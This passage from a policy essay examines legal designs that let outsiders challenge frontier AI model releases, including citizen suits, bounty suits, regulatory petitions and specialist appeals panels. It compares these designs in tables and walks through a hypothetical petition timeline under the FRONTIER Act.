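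The law would have to define a release, which is difficult because models keep changing. Ball (2025) observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly. A right to contest every update would be unworkable, while a right limited to new models would miss important changes to old ones. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, offers a usable compromise. Its reporting duties also apply to a "substantial modification", such as publishing a model's weights or adding a feature that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

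Another option is to pay outsiders to enforce the law. Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government. The government can take over the case, and the person who brought it normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. A California labour law similarly lets workers sue for penalties their employer owes the state and keep a share.

A bounty law for AI would have let the Midas Project take its complaint about OpenAI to a judge instead of waiting for the attorney general. The reward might have been too small, since SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million and a 25% share would be at most $250,000. Penalties under the FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million a day, so a 60-day breach might earn the person who reported it $15 million. That is enough to attract good lawyers, but also people looking for trivial breaches.

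Bounty suits also have an advantage in federal court, because the person suing doesn't need an injury of her own. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that someone suing under the False Claims Act has standing because the government has assigned her part of its own claim. This advantage may not last, since a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that these suits unconstitutionally give private people the executive's power. Bounty suits also work best after a breach has led to a penalty, so they would seldom stop a release.

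### Asking someone else to act

Outsiders could petition a regulator instead of suing the developer. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets anyone ask the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a chemical. The agency has 90 days to answer, and if it refuses or misses the deadline, the petitioner can take the evidence to a judge, who considers it afresh. In November 2016 a group used this right to ask for a ban on adding fluoride to drinking water, and the agency refused within three months. In September 2024, almost eight years after the petition, a judge ruled for the group and ordered the agency to respond to the risk, but let it choose how. A petition right for AI would need much shorter deadlines.

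An independent appeals panel could decide faster and with more expertise. When a company applies to build a nuclear reactor in the United States, people whose interests the licence could affect can ask for a hearing before a panel, which usually has one lawyer and two technical experts. The Center for AI Policy's randomly chosen judges and appeals board are similar. But a legislature would have to open the appeal to outsiders and bar the developer from releasing the model until the panel decided.

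A funded public advocate would help groups that could not afford to use any of these rights. In 1976, Pennsylvania created a Consumer Advocate to represent customers when its utility commission sets prices. The utilities pay for the office. A similar advocate for AI releases could hire testers and read confidential reports that campaign groups could not see.

The 2024 model bill apparently had a version of this too. Jules Robins, who read it at Mowshowitz's request, praised it for giving a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough, but worried that confidentiality rules could obstruct the bill's Deputy Administrator for Public Interest. A new governor or president might also appoint an advocate friendly to the industry, and an advocate with a small staff might ignore the hospital group's fears in favour of more popular causes.

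| Design | Who holds the right | Trigger | Who judges | Standard | Possible order | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuit over harm (2024 model bill and several later bills) | Injured people | An injury | A court | A defect, or strict liability | Compensation | After release |
| Citizen suit (design option) | People whom the model threatens, after notice to the attorney general | A breach, such as a skipped test | A court | The statute and the developer's own framework | Run the test, or hold the model | Before release, if they learn in time |
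| Bounty suit (design option) | Anyone with evidence, unless the attorney general takes over | A breach that carries a penalty | A court | The same | A penalty, which the person shares with the state | Mostly after |
| Petition (design option) | Anyone | Evidence of danger | A regulator, then a court | The danger the statute describes | Limits on the model, or a new decision by the regulator | Either |
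| Binding appeals panel (adapted from the 2024 model bill) | Affected people and groups | A planned release or substantial modification | Specialists | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Delay, conditions or refusal | Before |
| Public advocate (adapted from the 2024 model bill) | An official | Any of the above | Whoever hears the case | The standard for that procedure | Whatever that body can order | Either |

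### Lawsuits without victims

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Goldberg and Hansen argued against private enforcement. Both work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They accept that people injured by AI should be able to sue under existing law, but they object to letting lawyers collect penalties on behalf of people who have lost nothing.

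Their most striking example is an Illinois law on fingerprints and other biometric data. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that people could sue under it without showing any harm. The number of cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The burger chain White Castle faced up to $17 billion in damages for scanning its workers' fingerprints without the required disclosures. Companies facing such suits often settle even if they expect to win, because a trial could cost millions and a loss could ruin them.

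Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which reported that these cases paid the people represented $506 each on average and their lawyers $11.5 million. This appears to compare one person's payment with the lawyers' fee for a whole case, so the figures do not show that lawyers took most of the money. If 50,000 people had each received $506, for example, their total would have been more than $25 million.

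The paper argues more persuasively that an attorney general can use judgement by investigating before suing, distinguishing an honest mistake from a deliberate one, and letting a cooperative company fix the problem. California's attorney general said in 2021 that 75% of the companies he had warned under the state's privacy law had then complied. A lawyer working for a share of the penalty has less reason to be patient. Goldberg and Hansen add that the cost of lawsuits could hold back American developers and push customers towards cheaper and less safe foreign systems.

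National Law Review raises a related concern that Blackburn's bill might leave smaller developers unable to defend themselves against officials and private plaintiffs at once. A law limited to frontier developers would largely avoid that problem.

Many of the worst cases combined a fixed sum per violation with thousands of violations. Illinois changed its law in 2024 so that each person could recover damages only once, however often a company had scanned the same fingerprint. If a citizen suit could win only a court order and reasonable legal fees, lawyers would have much less reason to look for technical errors. Requiring notice before a suit would also give the developer a chance to run the missing test, much like the warnings Goldberg and Hansen favour.

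These limits would not stop a group from threatening delay to get paid for dropping a weak lawsuit. To discourage this, a legislature could require a judge to approve and publish any settlement. If a developer announces a model a week before releasing it, a group that must wait out a 60-day notice period can't sue until after the release, unless the law also makes the developer announce its plans earlier.

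Goldberg and Hansen want to leave enforcement to officials, but officials can decide to do nothing. The Midas Project, for example, had seen no public result nine months after its complaint. Their examples, such as a discriminatory insurance contract, also involve mistakes that a regulator can correct after finding them. Waiting until someone is injured is much harder to justify if the first injury could be a catastrophe.

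Legislators have mostly agreed with Goldberg and Hansen so far. The Vermont legislature's first change to a 2025 AI bill was to remove its private right of action. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a privacy bill partly because it let people sue, even though that right would have lasted only two years and covered few companies.

### Delay, rivals, judges and secrets

Delaying a release would keep useful models from hospitals and other customers. It could also help a less careful competitor, which might release its own model while a court held back a safer one.

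Courts have a partial remedy for wrongful delay. Someone who asks a federal judge for a temporary order usually has to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the order proves wrong. But if a delay cost a developer $2 million a day, a bond covering a 30-day hold would be $60 million, far more than a campaign group could raise. A bond of $10,000 would let the group sue but would hardly compensate the developer. Judges often accept small bonds from environmental groups, and a panel could do the same once it found that the evidence raised a serious question.

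Narrow orders would make delays less harmful. The FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict a model for particular users or purposes, so the hospital group could ask the developer to withhold only the model's hacking abilities from unvetted customers. This would work only if the developer could reliably separate those abilities from ordinary programming. No American procedure would delay a foreign developer that released its model abroad.

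A rival company would gain the most from delaying a release, and OpenAI's lawyer has already accused Elon Musk of using the courts to sabotage a competitor. A law could bar competitors from suing, make plaintiffs disclose who funds them, and require anyone who sues in bad faith to pay the developer's legal fees. A determined rival might still fund a nonprofit that looks independent. The risk of paying those fees would also deter a small group more than a large company.

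Rivals are sometimes right, though, and their engineers may be best able to recognise a dangerous model. Rivals could send their evidence to a public advocate, who would decide whether to bring a case. This would reduce their control over the timing of a case without suppressing a genuine warning.

Judges are poorly prepared for these disputes. A judge who usually hears contract cases would struggle to tell whether a test showed that a model could hack into a hospital's computers, especially if distinguished experts testified for both sides. Technical panels would help, but few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for developers or hope to. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have kept people out of senior posts for three years after they left a frontier developer. Mowshowitz worried about people moving between government and industry but thought the restriction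 might be too harsh.

Lawsuits could expose trade secrets, users' conversations and instructions for getting around a model's safeguards. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Courts can restrict such evidence to approved lawyers and experts, or hear it in private. Britain uses security-cleared "special advocates" in cases involving secret intelligence, but they generally cannot discuss the secret material with the people they represent. An advocate for the hospital group might therefore miss a testing error that the group's own expert would have noticed.

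### Trading lawsuits for oversight

Ball proposed reducing outsiders' power to sue in exchange for more inspection. He was then a fellow at Fathom, which later backed the FRONTIER Act. Under his proposal, a developer could choose oversight by a government-authorised private body. If that body found that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Tort lawsuits seek compensation for people injured by wrongs such as carelessness.

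Like Fathom, Ball wanted several private bodies to compete, with safeguards against a "race to the bottom". Because the scheme would be voluntary, it would have to offer developers something better than existing law. Protection from lawsuits is a plausible incentive, since a single attack could lead to thousands of claims.

In this design, the developer holds the right. It starts the process, a private body judges the developer against the heightened standard, and approval protects it from some claims instead of leading to an order. Oversight would start before an attack, which improves on compensation alone. But a hospital harmed by a third party's misuse of the model could no longer bring its most likely claim. The developer could still face civil-rights and consumer-protection claims, though these would do little for the hospital.

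The exchange could still benefit the public. A competent inspector might prevent a criminal's attack, whereas the hospital might struggle to prove afterwards that the developer was responsible for it. Whether the exchange is fair depends on the quality of the inspection, which outsiders would find hard to judge. A legislature could improve the terms by withdrawing protection from developers that mislead their inspectors, or by making protected developers pay into a fund for victims. It could also let outsiders challenge a certificate before a panel, which would give them a right to contest without bringing back every lawsuit.

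### One petition, step by step

Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with a hypothetical addition to Section 8, which covers emergency orders. The addition would let anyone petition the Secretary of Commerce to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to answer in writing within 30 days, silence would count as a refusal, and the petitioner could challenge a refusal in federal court. A 30-day deadline would be consistent with the rest of the bill, which would give the Secretary only 14 days to answer a developer that asked for an order to be lifted.

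On day 0, a developer announces that it will release a model in a week. The campaign group's expert cannot use the new model yet, so she tests the previous one. It helps her break into a copy of the records software that a local hospital uses. She files a petition on day 5, but the Secretary could reasonably reply that her results concern the wrong model.

On day 7, the developer releases the new model and a report on its risks. The expert can now test the model. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, so she has to show that the model adds to what they could find without it. A count of its harmful answers would not show that. She asks 20 volunteers with no hacking experience to attack the copied software. Eight of the ten who use the model get in, compared with one of the ten who use only a search engine.

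The experiment shows that the model helps attackers, but the group must also show that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. An attack on one hospital might not do that, so the group would have a better case if hundreds of hospitals used the same software. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes American medical payments, cost its owner about $3 billion, although much of that might not count as property damage. The Secretary could also say that the risk is not imminent because nobody knows of a planned attack.

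The government could collect better evidence than the group. Under another section of the bill, officials could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after a substantial modification. The petition rule could require them to order one whenever a petition passed a first check. But the assessment report would be exempt from public records law, so the group would also need a right to have its expert or a public advocate read it in confidence.

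An overworked office might not answer a petition within 30 days. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes its new Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of the definitions, then relies on that official for most of the work. If hundreds of people filed petitions, many could get no answer. If the law treated silence as refusal, they could go to court, but a judge would have no reasons to examine and might just order the government to provide some.

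In this example, the Secretary refuses on day 35 because the danger is not imminent, and the group sues on day 40. Suing, unlike petitioning, requires a personal connection to the danger. The local hospital therefore joins the case, since the expert has broken into a copy of the hospital's software. A judge might still find that any attack depended too much on the choices of unknown criminals. A state attorney general might be a safer plaintiff. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" when it let the state challenge the EPA's refusal of a petition on greenhouse gases.

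The result would also depend on how closely the judge examined the evidence. Under the bill's standard for developers' challenges, the judge would decide whether the Secretary had acted unlawfully or arbitrarily, not whether the model was dangerous. The Secretary could therefore win with a sensible explanation, even if the judge would have decided differently. Having the judge weigh the evidence afresh, as for toxic chemicals, would help the group but would probably take longer.

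Suppose the judge rules on day 90 that the Secretary ignored the volunteers' results, and orders a new decision within 30 days. The Secretary restricts the model on day 120. The group has won, but attackers have had the model for almost four months.

| Day | Step | How the petition could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer announces the model | The group cannot test it |
| 5 | The group files its petition | Its evidence concerns an older model |
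| 7 | The developer releases the model | Any order will come after release |
| 35 | The Secretary refuses | The harm is too small or not imminent |
| 40 | The group and a hospital sue | The judge finds that neither has standing |
| 90 | The judge orders a new decision | The judge could instead defer to the Secretary |
| 120 | The Secretary restricts the model | Attackers have already used it |

A late order would still have some value because, unless it stated otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. But it could not recall weights the developer had already published.

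Two changes would let the petition take effect before the release. The law could require developers to give 45 days' notice and let a public advocate's experts test the model during that time. If the group filed on day 5, the Secretary would have to answer by day 35, ten days before the release. The law could also require a specialist panel to review each petition within five days. If the panel found a serious danger, the Secretary would have to issue a provisional order, which the bill already allows before a full technical assessment. That order would keep the model off the market while the Secretary examined the evidence.

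Every developer, even one with a safe model, would then have to wait at least 45 days. An exception for urgent security fixes would reduce the harm but give developers a reason to describe ordinary releases as urgent. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, so the Secretary would need a final order to hold the model longer.
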